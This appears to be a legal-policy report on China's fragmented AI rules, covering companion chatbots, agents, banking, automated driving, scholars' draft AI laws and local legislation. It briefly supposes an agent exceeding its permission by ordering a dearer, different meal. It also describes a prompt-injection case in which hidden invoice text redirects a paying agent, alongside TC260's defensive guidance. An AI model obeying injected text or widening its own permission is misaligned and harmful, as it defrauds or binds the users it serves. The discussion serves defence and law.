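| Banking and insurance | Guidelines from financial regulators | Guidance | In drafting when last reported, in July |
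| Automated driving | Revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law | Law | First reading in August, not yet passed |

### Companion chatbots

The CAC and four other agencies issued the measures on human-like services. The measures cover services for the public in mainland China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Customer service, office assistants, education and research are exempt if they involve no such interaction.

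Officials were worried about emotional dependence, especially among young people. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots amid emotional dependency* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors. More than 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI.

The main duties, as set out in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation, are:

- **Dependence:** Providers may not flatter users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use.
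- **Emergencies:** If a user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must step in and alert the user's guardian or emergency contact.
- **Minors:** Providers may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners. Children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent for any other human-like service.
- **Training:** Providers need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from users' chats, unless a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise.
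- **Assessment:** Providers must assess a service's safety before launch, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The report goes to the provincial office of the CAC.

Where no other law sets a penalty, fines for serious violations run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan if the violation harmed someone's life or health. Regulators can also order a provider to stop the service, which would cost the provider of a popular app far more than a fine.

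Several platforms withdrew features before the measures took effect. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that Tencent removed custom characters from its Yuanbao assistant in June. On 3 July ByteDance told users that Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, would close its custom "agents" on 15 July. Alibaba announced the next day that Qwen would disable human-like and user-made agents on 10 July and its other agent functions by 15 July.

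Li describes these steps as a suspension of role-play features "pending further review". But the closures also affected tutors and assistants that users had built with the same tools. Doubao's users would be unable to view or recover their data in the app after 15 October, which looks more like a permanent closure than a pause.

The measures did not require this, since adults may still have AI companions. Doubao's notice sent users to a separate companion app, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). ByteDance may have wanted to keep the new duties away from its main chatbot to avoid asking a huge number of people for their age and an emergency contact. Doubao attributed the change to "product function adjustments".

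ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) reports that one woman cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that other users described an "emotional void". The people most dependent on a companion had the most to lose from a sudden closure, yet the measures require only advance notice, with no minimum period. The measures also give users a right to copy their chat records, but Qwen was due to disable user-made agents five days before that right took effect.

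In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) criticise the measures for unclear definitions and for not making clear which companies they bind. They propose separating the duties of direct and indirect providers, which could help a developer that only supplies the model behind someone else's companion app. They also propose considering users' mental condition when identifying vulnerable people. The present measures have special protections for minors and the elderly, so a severely depressed 35-year-old gets fewer protections than a healthy 75-year-old.

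### AI agents

The CAC, the NDRC and the information ministry issued the agent guidelines. DLA Piper reports that the guidelines define agents as autonomous systems that can perceive, remember, make decisions and carry them out. The custom "agents" that Doubao closed were mostly characters to talk to, so many would not meet this definition.

The guidelines largely promote the use of agents. They name 19 scenarios in which the government wants people to use them, in fields such as scientific research and public services, and call for technical standards and for agents to be safe and controllable. The State Council's sentence is about scenarios to regulate, which may not be the same ones.

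More practical advice came in July 2026 from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, in security guidelines for organisations that use agents. Suppose a company's agent reads incoming invoices and pays them. A criminal sends an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to pay a different account, a trick known as prompt injection. Under TC260's guidelines, the company should:

1. choose an agent with built-in protections, such as an isolated environment and a log of its actions, and use a model that has completed its filing
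2. give the agent only the access it needs, and decide in advance which operations a person must confirm
3. limit the personal data it shares with the agent, and check the agent's long-term memory files
4. wipe the data and cancel the agent's passwords and keys when it stops using the agent

If large payments to new accounts needed confirmation, an employee would have a chance to notice the fraud, though a busy one might approve the payment anyway. Neither set of guidelines is binding, so neither can settle whether the company, the agent's developer or the model's developer bears the loss.

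Zhao explains that China's earlier AI rules gave little guidance on agents. Those rules still apply where they fit. For instance, an agent that leaks customers' records could put its operator in breach of the Personal Information Protection Law. The effect of the new guidelines is hard to judge so far because they carry no penalties and companies do not have to report whether they follow them.

### Banking and insurance

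The financial guidelines are the least certain of the four instruments. In her July 2026 article, Li wrote that regulators were still drafting them, but she also listed requirements "imposed by the financial regulators". Some of these requirements may therefore already apply in another form. She gave no title or date for the guidelines.

According to Li, a risk control committee would have to approve high-risk uses. Banks and insurers would also have to manage AI systems throughout their life cycle and file "external model deployments" with the CAC. "External" could mean models that customers use or models that a bank buys from outside, and the second meaning would cover many more systems.

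The ban on using personal information as training data could have the largest effect. If it has no exceptions, a bank could not train on customers' data even with consent that satisfies the Personal Information Protection Law. That would protect customers, who may feel unable to refuse a request from the bank that holds their mortgage. It would also make fraud detectors harder to train, because the bank would have to anonymise its transaction records first and might lose details that help to identify fraud.

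### Automated driving

Driving is the only one of the four uses whose main new rules would rank as a law. They are in a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which was open for public comment until 26 September 2026. An unofficial English translation, *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)*, has nine articles on automated vehicles.

The draft distinguishes automated driving from driver assistance. An automated driving system performs all the driving tasks under the conditions it was designed for, while driver assistance performs only some of them. Legally, a car with only driver assistance is an ordinary car, as is an automated car with its system switched off. Zheng Zhifeng, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told China Youth Daily that some people had trusted driver assistance too much and failed to take over in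 time, causing serious accidents. The draft would forbid carmakers from exaggerating what their automated systems can do.

A manufacturer could get permission to produce an automated vehicle model only after the model passed a test of whether it obeys traffic rules. The system must not switch on outside the conditions it was designed for. Insurance would be compulsory, and regulators could suspend a dangerous system or order a recall.

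Under a draft amendment to China's road traffic law, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for traffic violations that occur while the automated system is driving. Beijing News reported that a company claiming the system was not responsible would have to prove it. Reuters' *China proposes road traffic law amendment with autonomous vehicles section, Xinhua says* (2026) describes the draft as clarifying liability, but this provision covers violations, not compensation for victims.

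If a car in automated mode runs a red light and injures a cyclist who has done nothing wrong, the police would deal with the manufacturer over the red light. The compulsory insurance would pay the cyclist first, and the "motor vehicle party" would owe the rest. The chapter on automated vehicles does not specify whether this party is the owner, the person in the front seat or the manufacturer.

The Supreme People's Court gave judges guidance on 7 September 2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). Crash victims can claim against the manufacturer or seller if a defect in the car caused the crash, and courts can order companies to hand over the car's driving records. Without those records, a victim could hardly prove a software fault.

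The draft road safety law is too recent to have had an effect of its own, but the first cars with Level 3 systems are already on public roads in designated areas. These cars drive themselves in certain conditions but need a person ready to take over. China Daily's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) also reports that test vehicles have covered more than 220 million kilometres. A mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems will take effect on 1 July 2027, whether or not the revised law has passed by then.

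### Why officials regulate by use

The four uses can harm people in very different ways, and different ministries understand those harms. The police know how to investigate a crash and financial regulators know how a bank approves loans, but neither has much experience with teenagers' attachment to chatbots.

Speed is another reason. In May 2026 Vice Justice Minister Wu Zeng praised short, narrowly focused legislation as a way to respond quickly, as Huanqiu reported. Her examples included food safety and cruise ships but not AI, though the companion measures follow the same method.

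Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, describes two approaches in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). In "trigger-based" regulation, officials let a technology develop and intervene when a concrete risk appears. In "sandbox" regulation, they must act before the technology can lawfully operate. Her example is driverless cars, which need permission to use public roads. Companion chatbots fit the trigger-based approach, since millions of people could use them before any special rules existed. A single timetable for both would have either delayed carmakers or made officials regulate companion chatbots before they knew how the chatbots affect people.

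### Products with several uses

The disadvantage is greatest for a company whose product has several uses. Duan Zhichao, Wang Yuting and colleagues (2026) of Han Kun, in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, describe layers of rules for conversation, virtual characters and physical robots, with ethics review underneath. Consider a robot for elderly people that chats, shows a face on a screen, reminds its owner to take medicine and orders groceries:

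| Feature | Rules or guidance |
|---|---|
| Friendly conversation | Companion measures, and the rules on generative AI, filing and labelling |
| Face on the screen | Draft measures on digital virtual humans, published in April 2026 |
| Moving body | Standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI |
| Medicine reminders | Health regulators' rules, if the reminders count as a health service |
| Ordering groceries | Agent guidelines |
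| Influence on the owner's emotions | Ethics review, possibly by outside experts |

Much of the paperwork would overlap. The safety assessment for AI companions covers training data and protective measures, which officials also examine for a chatbot's service filing. Adding a human-like feature later requires another assessment. A large company can pay for that assessment or move the feature to a separate app, but a small one may have to drop the feature.

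The borders between uses are also uncertain. A study assistant is exempt from the companion measures only while it involves no continuing emotional interaction. If a student talks to it every night and it answers like a friend, the exemption may no longer apply, whatever the company calls the product. A company that makes only bookkeeping software, however, can ignore the companion measures. If the rules were broader, it might have to comply with them.

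### What a general law might settle

A general law could usefully start by defining an AI agent and distinguishing the company that develops a model from the one that builds a service on it, so that each sector regulator could use the same terms. The law could also let several regulators rely on one assessment of a model, with each checking only what was specific to its field. Training data needs few separate rules for each use, since the companion measures largely repeat the 2023 requirements on lawful sources, labelling and diversity.

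China has no formal system of risk tiers for AI, according to DLA Piper. The companion measures call for supervision by type and level but do not set the levels. Each ministry could sort the products it knows if the tiers depended on use, but the general law would have to set tiers based on what a model can do, because no single ministry sees all of a model's uses.

Human oversight takes a different form in each field. An employee confirms an agent's payment, a committee approves a bank's system in advance, and a companion service alerts a user's family. Shanghai's rules for driverless test vehicles normally require one remote safety officer per vehicle, or one for every three with special approval. A general law could require that a responsible person be able to stop any high-risk system, but it could not sensibly set one reaction time for all of them, because people need to intervene much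 faster with a car than with a loan decision.

Details such as two-hour reminders, traffic tests and compulsory car insurance would probably stay in sector rules. The traffic bill already takes this approach, referring to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law for the data that cars collect, and adding its own rules on driving. Legal Daily reported that the bill would also bar online platforms from using algorithms to push workers, such as delivery riders, into breaking traffic rules. The 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms already protect these workers' pay and rest, so even a general law with a chapter on algorithms might not contain all the rules on algorithms.

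## What expert drafts and local laws would combine

The government has not published a draft of its AI law, but scholars have written their own, and several cities and provinces are preparing local AI laws. These texts show what a single statute could look like, though none of them binds the officials who will write the national law.

At least three groups of scholars have each drafted a full statute. A team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released a "model law" in August 2023 and has since revised it several times. Seven scholars from universities and a government research institute circulated a text usually called the scholars' draft in March 2024. Zhejiang University published version 1.0 of its draft on 24 September 2026 and version 2.0 on 7 November.

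Expert drafts sometimes directly shape official bills, but they can also have little or no effect. DigiChina recalls that a government office asked scholars at the same academy to work on a personal information law. They finished a draft in 2005, but the project stalled for years, and little of their text is visible in the law that China passed in 2021. The model law may have better prospects, because the experts who wrote its second version included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). But when a journal at Beihang University brought members of both earlier groups together in 2024, its editors noted that the scholars still disagreed about the law's aims, structure and specific rules.

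### Regulators, permits and risk levels

DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) contains a complete English translation of the first version of the model law, and *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contains one of the scholars' draft. The Zhejiang entries in the tables below come from press accounts, so the draft may cover topics marked "not reported".

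| | Model law 1.0 (2023) | Scholars' draft (2024) | Zhejiang drafts (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 73 articles in 7 chapters | 96 articles in 9 chapters | Version 1.0: 99 articles in 8 chapters |
| Regulator | A new National AI Office | Existing ministries, with a coordinating mechanism | Not reported |
| Approval or risk levels | Permits for products on a "negative list", filing for the rest | Extra duties for "critical AI" | Assessment of whether a system suits its task, and some banned uses |
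| Liability | Company must prove it was not at fault | The same, but only for critical AI | Version 2.0, on agents: by fault, control and contribution to the harm |
| Highest fine | 50 million yuan or 4% of annual revenue | 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue | Not reported |

Suppose a company wants to sell hospitals a system that looks for tumours in scans. Under the model law, the National AI Office would decide whether such systems belong on the negative list. If they did, the company would need a permit before it began research and development. It would have to be established in China, have a Chinese citizen in charge, and employ specialists in quality control and human supervision. The Office would have 10 working days for a preliminary check and 45 days for the full review, which it could extend by 10 days. If a later improvement changed the system's risks, the company would have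 to apply again.

The permit would be awkward to obtain at the research stage because the application must include a safety assessment of a system that the company is not yet allowed to build. If the system were not on the list, the company would only have to file it within ten working days of launch.

The scholars' draft would not require a general permit for AI, though the company would still need any licence that other laws require. The scanner would probably count as critical AI, which includes systems with a significant impact on people's lives, freedom or dignity. The company would have seven working days to register after officials notified it. It would also need a safety department, a named person in charge and an emergency plan, and would have to assess risks at least once a year.

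Critical AI also includes AI used in critical infrastructure, and foundation models (large models that other products build on) above a certain level of computing power, parameters and scale of use. The cutoff for foundation models resembles the European Union's computing threshold, but the scholars did not propose a number.

Zhejiang 1.0 takes a different approach. Sun Xiaoxia, the law professor who presented the draft, told Red Star News that the risk comes from a mismatch between what a system can do, how reliable its judgement is and what people ask it to do, and not from its power alone. The draft therefore grades three things:

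- **Capability:** four levels, from assisting a person to acting autonomously, depending on matters such as which tools the system can use and how long it can run.
- **Cognitive maturity:** four levels, based on accuracy, whether its confidence matches its accuracy, how well it recognises unusual inputs, and whether a person can take over.
- **Task:** three levels of impact, based on how serious, widespread and reversible the harm could be.

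Tasks are presumed to be high-impact if they affect life and health, personal freedom, education, jobs, major property or public safety. The tumour scanner would be in that group. Sun used medical images as an example, saying that AI can analyse huge numbers of them quickly but that its reasoning is limited in difficult and unusual cases. The scanner might therefore suit routine screening but not the diagnosis of rare diseases. Sun would move a system that performs poorly to simpler work instead of scrapping it.

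This is more precise than a list of product types, but it would be hard to administer. The three scales have 48 combinations, and the company would have to assess each version of the scanner for each purpose and setting. Sun acknowledged that the team still had to work out how to test cognitive maturity and how large a gap counts as a mismatch, and until it does, two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same scanner.

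### The six areas in the drafts

The two earlier drafts predate the State Council's list of common elements, so they were not written to match it. They still cover much of it:

| Area | Model law 1.0 | Scholars' draft | Zhejiang drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | More public data and shared databases; measures against bias in training data | Public data pools; quality of training data; privacy | Version 2.0: giving an agent a task does not in itself make its use of personal information lawful |
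| Computing power | Public computing resources; trade in capacity | The same, plus access for small firms and takeover of failing operators | Not reported |
| Algorithms | Permits or filing; explanations of decisions | Explanations; right to have a decision redone with a person involved | Version 1.0: assessment of fit |
| Property rights | General protection of intellectual property; silent on training and on data property rights | Free use of works for training under conditions; rights in AI output; silent on data property rights | Version 1.0 addresses training on artists' work; the rule is not reported |
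| Cybersecurity | Testing before launch; repair of flaws; incident reports | The same, plus yearly assessments for critical AI | Version 2.0: protection of agents' passwords and tools against hijacking |
| Supply-chain security | Silent on securing supplies; allows retaliation against foreign restrictions | Trusted hardware and software; allows retaliation | Not reported |

Both earlier drafts treat computing power mainly as something for the state to promote. Article 16 of the scholars' draft "assures that small- and medium-sized enterprises have access to inclusive public compute". This is closer to a policy goal than to a right, because the article sets no price or minimum amount and does not let a small firm sue a provider that turns it away.

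Two other provisions on computing have more force. If a data centre's operator could no longer run it, or serious risks arose, a provincial authority could appoint another company to take over. Article 15 would also require computing sites to use "secure and trustworthy basic software and hardware" for supply-chain security. The draft does not define "trustworthy". If officials decided foreign chips did not qualify, the article could turn today's mostly unpublished restrictions on buying them into a legal duty.

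Article 24 of the scholars' draft is close to the free exception for training that developers want. It would let a developer train on copyrighted material without permission or payment if the use is "different from the original purpose or function of the data", does not affect the data's normal use and does not unreasonably harm the owner. The developer would have to mark the source conspicuously.

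A company that trains a general language model on a novel could argue that training serves a different purpose from reading, which is what people buy novels for. A company that trains an image generator on an illustrator's drawings, and then sells pictures in her style, would find it harder to show that it had not unreasonably harmed her. The duty to mark sources is hard to apply to either company, because a model may learn from millions of works and the article does not specify where the marks should go.

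Under Article 36, people could get copyright in AI-generated content based on how much they contributed to the final result, much as the Beijing court decided in *Li v. Liu*. They would have to disclose that AI had generated most of the content. If the user and the AI provider had not agreed on who owned the rights, the user would own them.

The academy's team added provisions on training data, AI output and infringement in version 2.0 of the model law, according to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024). Caixin reports that the Zhejiang team set out to answer, among other questions, whether a company may train a model on illustrators' work without permission in Zhejiang 1.0. Sun did not give the answer in his interview with Red Star News. The answer would be worth knowing because the team visited more than 20 AI and internet companies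 during the drafting, most of which would not have welcomed a ban on unlicensed training.

### Who pays when AI causes harm

The legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng told Legal Daily that the law should separate the responsibilities of developers, providers and users. The scholars' draft does so in the most detail. Suppose the scanner misses a tumour and a patient loses months of treatment. She could have several claims:

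- **Against the provider:** Because the scanner is critical AI, the company that provides it must pay unless it can prove that it was not at fault. With ordinary AI, the provider is liable only if it failed to carry out its duties.
- **Against the hospital:** The hospital is liable if it was at fault. Doctors may use AI decisions only "as a reference", so a doctor who simply accepted the result could well have been careless.
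- **Against the producer or seller:** The patient can claim if a defect in the product caused the harm.
- **Against an insurer:** If the provider or hospital has insurance for the product, the insurer pays first and whoever caused the harm pays the rest.

The burden of proof could easily decide the case. The patient does not have the company's test results or its records of the scan, and so may be unable to show what went wrong. If the company has to prove that it was careful, it has a reason to produce them.

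If the scanner also relies on another company's foundation model, that company would share full liability only if it did nothing even though it knew, or should have known, that its customer was using the model to break the law. The developer of an open-source model would be exempt even then.

The first version of the model law would have required companies to prove they were not at fault, whatever kind of AI was involved, so a recipe app would have faced the same rule as a tumour scanner. Version 3.0, from June 2025, added a "safe harbour" that limits liability for generative AI. In *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues present it as a way to balance innovation with accountability, particularly when it is uncertain who or what caused the harm. Victims also most need help in those cases, because they are least able to prove their claims.

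The Supreme People's Court favored developers in its opinions of September 2026. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, told the state broadcaster CCTV that under the opinions a company is liable only if it is at fault. He said open-source developers could be exempt because they share their work for free and cannot control what others do with it. If a car with driver assistance crashes, the driver, producer and seller each pay according to their responsibility, or equally if the court cannot separate their shares.

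The court could not have adopted the scholars' rule for critical AI on its own, because under the Civil Code courts may presume a defendant was at fault only where a law provides for it. If the government wants companies to bear the burden of proof for medical scanners and other risky systems, it will need a statute.

### An agent orders the wrong meal

Zhejiang 2.0 adds rules for AI agents, which neither of the earlier groups covered in its first text. 杨 (2026), in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, describes a case in which a user wants one meal and the agent orders another. Li Wenlong, who wrote the provisions, treats as separate questions what the user allowed the agent to do, whether the order binds the user, and who bears the loss.

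An AI agent's provider must let users set the purpose of a task, the limits of the agent's permission, how long the permission lasts and whether the agent may pass the task on. The agent may not widen its permission by reinterpreting the task. If a user asks for beef noodles costing up to 40 yuan and the agent orders seafood rice for 65, it breaks the limits on both dish and price. If she had told it to choose any meal for up to 70 yuan, the same order would have been allowed, even if a cheaper dish was available. If she had only asked it to compare two restaurants' prices, it could not have ordered at all.

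The agent's mistake does not automatically cancel the order. Permission to carry out a task is different from legal authority to make contracts in the user's name, although one instruction can give both. If the agent stays within that authority, the user is bound. If the agent exceeds it, the Civil Code's existing rules apply, and a court would consider what the restaurant saw, what it checked and whether it could reasonably rely on the order.

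A restaurant that received an ordinary paid order from the user's account would have a good argument that she was bound by it. The argument would be weaker if the order had included a note of her 40-yuan limit. She could stop the agent at any time before it paid, and the service would then have to prevent the payment. But stopping the agent would not cancel a valid contract that already existed, and whether she could get a refund is a separate question.

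Even if she has to pay the restaurant, she may be able to recover the money from whoever caused the error. The model's developer, the agent's provider, the ordering platform and any other company involved would each be responsible for the part it controlled, and their shares would depend on fault, control and how much each contributed to the loss. If the agent's provider had not built in a working spending limit, it would probably owe most of the 65 yuan. If the agent sent the right order and the platform's software changed the dish, the platform would be responsible.

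The companies would not automatically be liable for each other's shares. If two were equally at fault and one was bankrupt, the user might recover only half of her losses. If all of them had taken proper care and the agent still made a mistake, she might recover nothing.

She would not have to find out which company was responsible before complaining. The company that served her directly would have to accept the complaint, even if it blamed a supplier, though accepting it would not mean agreeing to pay. If she asked for specific records, such as the limits she set and the payment the agent made, the company holding them should normally reply within 15 working days. It could provide a summary if the records contained trade secrets. This procedure would help her more than the liability rules, since nobody would go to court over a 65-yuan meal.

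For actions that could cause serious or irreversible harm, such as a large bank transfer, the draft requires either confirmation by a person or limits set in advance, for example on the recipient and the maximum amount.

Zhejiang 2.0 also covers competition between platforms, which is not on the State Council's list. A food delivery platform that already lets its own AI agent order through a software interface could not refuse another company's agent merely because that company is a rival. The platform could still set reasonable conditions on security, capacity and cost. A platform with no such interface would not have to build one. The draft leaves open whether an agent may instead read the screen and imitate a user's taps.

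### Criticisms of the 2023 model law

In August 2023, DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, published comments by five outside specialists on the model law. Several of their criticisms apply to any general AI law, including the one the government is planning.

Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy, and Shi Mingli both objected that the negative list was undefined. The regulator would consider a product's importance and potential harm, but the model law named no types of product. It required the regulator to publish the list at least six months before the law took effect, so the legislature could have passed the law without seeing the list. Shi warned that a long or vague list could hold back the technology it was meant to spare.

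The academy's team kept the negative list in versions 2.0 and 3.0. According to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), version 2.0 clearly separates permits from registration to avoid an excessive burden on companies. This separation helps only if companies can tell which of the two they need. The scholars' categories of critical AI are clearer, and Zhejiang 1.0's list of high-impact tasks is clearer still, though the meaning of "major property" is open to dispute.

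Shi was also sceptical about the National AI Office. Chinese officials speak of nine dragons governing the water when many agencies claim power over the same matter. The Personal Information Protection Law made the CAC responsible for coordination, but supervision remained divided among several regulators. Shi thought the new office would need concrete powers, and that the law would have to limit those of existing agencies. The model law gave the office a list of powers but required other departments only to cooperate with it.

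The scholars' draft leaves the existing ministries in charge, which avoids a fight over a new agency and would make the law easier to pass. But a company with one product could still have several regulators. Version 3.0 of the model law calls for technically capable supervisors, which would help but would not determine which agency makes the final decision.

Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, pointed to overlaps with data protection law. Companies could reuse some existing work, such as impact assessments and privacy notices, but different filings and security assessments might cover the same system. Scholars told Caixin that Zhejiang 1.0 offers solutions to duplicated compliance, too many procedures before launch and the heavy burden on small firms. Sun described the assessment of fit as a common basis for supervision, market access and liability, which suggests that several regulators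 could use the same result. This would reduce companies' work only if the law also abolished some of the present filings. Otherwise the tumour scanner's developer would have one more assessment to complete, and would have to repeat it whenever the scanner or its use changed.

Qiheng Chen criticized the model law for treating open-source models like any others, even though their developers may be researchers who lack the resources for continuing compliance work. Later drafts addressed this criticism more fully than any other. Version 2.0 added rules on open source, and version 3.0 added incentives. The scholars' draft goes furthest by excluding free and open-source AI from the law altogether (Article 95).

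This exclusion is too broad. A company could escape every duty in the law by making its model free to download, even if the model is powerful enough to count as critical AI. The scholars could have exempted small projects but kept the safety duties on the most capable models, because any user can remove their safeguards.

Dorwart also observed that the model law had no list of prohibited applications. Zhejiang 1.0 does ban some uses, whatever their level of impact.

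Chen raised the more basic question of which harms are too new for existing laws to handle. The wrong meal order is only a partial example. Zhejiang 2.0 would create new duties on permissions, records and complaints, but it would leave the hardest question, whether the order binds the user, to the Civil Code.

### Local laws as trials

Local legislatures can pass regulations for their own areas as long as they stay within national law. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI laws in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, mainly to build up the industry. Only one of the seven chapters in Shenzhen's regulation is about governance.

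Many more places joined in 2026. According to the news magazine Outlook Weekly, the position in mid-October was as follows:

| Place | Stage |
|---|---|
| Guangzhou | Revised draft due for a third review |
| Jiangsu province, Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi, Xiamen | At first review, with a second to follow |
| Hangzhou, Guangdong province | Public comment held, first review expected soon |

Hangzhou is home to many AI companies. Its development and reform commission wrote the city's draft, which was open for public comment until 27 August 2026. The local newspaper 每日商报 reported that the draft was the first in China with a separate chapter on open source. The chapter covers communities, a possible foundation, licences, compliance certificates and ways to evaluate contributors' work. Unlike the scholars' complete exclusion, the draft also proposes graded safety assessments for open-source technology.

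Hangzhou wants to build computing facilities with other regions and schedule work across them, because it does not have enough capacity of its own. It can sign agreements and pay for capacity, but only national rules could require a data centre in another province to accept its jobs. The draft also has provisions on producing, allocating and using the tokens that AI services charge for.

The draft would "moderately" widen the reasonable use of copyrighted material as training data while protecting lawful rights. Hangzhou has little power to do this, because a local regulation cannot add an exception to the Copyright Law. The city could advise developers or encourage local officials to be lenient, but an illustrator could still sue for infringement. A proposed exemption from liability for open-source data has the same problem, since a city cannot take away someone's right to compensation under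 the Civil Code.

Local rules on algorithms and jobs are more practical. Hangzhou would make algorithm providers assess fairness and explain their systems' basic principles and limits to users. Jiangsu would require understandable explanations of decisions in fields such as health care, finance and the courts. Hangzhou's draft also aims to stop employers from using AI as a pretext for dismissals. A court in the city has already ruled in a worker's favour in this kind of dispute. Nanjing and Hangzhou would let companies test, within set limits, technologies whose risks are uncertain.

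These trials could inform the national law if someone checks the results. When Shenzhen's legislature inspected how officials were applying the 2022 regulation, it found that they sometimes published lists of possible uses for AI but put too few of them into practice. The city took up the legislature's recommendations in later policies. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, describe a similar path from local experiments to national standards in automated driving and financial AI. Most of the 2026 local laws are still drafts, so although they show what legislators want, it is too early to tell whether they work.

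Agreement between the local texts and the expert drafts is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because similar ideas in both may have come from the same people. The Zhejiang team wrote its draft while helping with research for two Hangzhou regulations, one of them on the AI industry.

Legislators and scholars told Outlook Weekly that some matters still need national rules, including companies' responsibilities, citizens' rights and supervision across regions. They want the national law to state that AI has no legal personality, so that a person or company always bears responsibility. They also want it to divide liability among AI's providers, deployers and users, and to set rules on intellectual property in training data and AI output.

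## What would change if one law joined the areas

A company that launches a chatbot in China can have to deal with all six of the State Council's areas of law within a few months. How much a single law would change for the company depends on the form of that law and on what each level of legal rule is allowed to do.

### One chatbot under the present rules

Suppose a small firm in Chengdu builds a chatbot that recommends local services. It trains the model partly on text from public web pages and rents AI chips from a data centre in Inner Mongolia. It adds a free, open-source search tool, written abroad, which finds web pages for the chatbot to quote. A month after the launch, the chatbot starts telling users that a dentist has lost her licence, when the authorities had in fact struck off another dentist with the same name. The first dentist loses patients before anyone tells her why.

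| Step | Main rules | Who enforces them | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping web pages | Personal Information Protection Law, Network Data Security Management Regulations, Copyright Law | CAC, police, copyright authorities | Gap: no clear rule on training |
| Training the model | Interim Measures on generative AI, national standards, ethics review measures | CAC and other ministries, the firm's own ethics committee | Conflict: the Measures accept legal grounds other than consent, but a test in one standard looks for records of consent |
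| Renting chips | Cybersecurity Law, the rental contract | Police, information ministry, courts | Gap: no default rule on who pays if the job fails |
| Adding the search tool | Cybersecurity Law | CAC, police | Gap: nobody has to check the tool for backdoors before the firm uses it |
| Getting clearance | Service filing | Provincial CAC, then national CAC | Conflict: the filing works like a licence but rests on a departmental rule |
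| Launching | Algorithm filing, labelling measures | CAC and three other regulators | Overlap: the firm describes the same system to the CAC twice |
| Running the service | Cybersecurity Law, incident reporting measures | CAC, police | Gap: the firm need not report a false answer about a person |
| Compensating the dentist | Civil Code, Personal Information Protection Law | Courts | Gap: no AI rule divides the loss between the firm and the tool's authors |

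Most of these problems are gaps or repeated paperwork. Outright contradictions are rarer, partly because Article 92 of the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) requires ministries to handle shared matters by either writing a joint rule or asking the State Council for an administrative regulation.

Where rules overlap, Article 29 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) allows only one fine for the same violation, under whichever provision sets the highest fine. If the firm's scraping broke both the Personal Information Protection Law and the Network Data Security Management Regulations, it would pay only one fine. The agency that opened the case first would handle it. A missing label and a missing filing are separate violations, though, so regulators could fine the firm for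 each.

The dentist's case is harder. She can sue the firm for harming her reputation, but the firm may blame the search tool, and only the firm has the records that would show what happened. Her better claim is probably that the firm mishandled her personal information, because the firm would then have to prove it was not at fault.

### What each rank of rule can do

Several problems in the table come from the low rank of the AI rules. A ministry cannot solve them by writing a stricter rule.

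Licensing is the clearest example of what one law would change. The National People's Congress' *Administrative Licensing Law of the People's Republic of China* (2003, amended 2019) defines a licence as permission for an activity that an agency grants after examining an application. Articles 14 and 15 allow laws, administrative regulations and State Council decisions to create licences, and allow local regulations and provincial government rules to do so within limits. Article 17 bars all other documents, including departmental rules, from creating them. Legislators excluded departmental rules deliberately, and China Daily's *Lawmakers work to reduce government power* (2002) reported that senior legislators were considering taking the power to create licences away from the State Council's departments.

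The service filing fits that definition rather well, so the firm could argue that the CAC had no power to create it.

Penalties follow a similar ladder:

| Measure | Law | Administrative regulation | Departmental rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New licence | Yes | Yes, if no law covers the matter | No |
| Fine | Yes | Yes, within any range a law has set | Normally up to 100,000 yuan |
| Suspending or closing a business | Yes | Yes, within any limits a law has set | Only where a higher text already allows it |
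| Detention | Yes | No | No |
| Crimes and their punishment | Yes | No | No |
| Basic rules of civil law | Yes | Only if the legislature authorises it, normally for no more than five years | No |

The 100,000 yuan limit comes from a State Council notice of November 2021 on the Administrative Penalty Law and applies where no law or administrative regulation covers the violation. The limit rises to 200,000 yuan for violations that harm people's lives, health or financial safety, and a ministry needs the State Council's approval to set a higher limit. This explains why fines in the algorithm rules stop at 100,000 yuan and those in the companion measures at 200,000. Guidelines and recommended standards cannot create any penalty, so regulators could not make the AI agent guidelines enforceable just by adding a fine.

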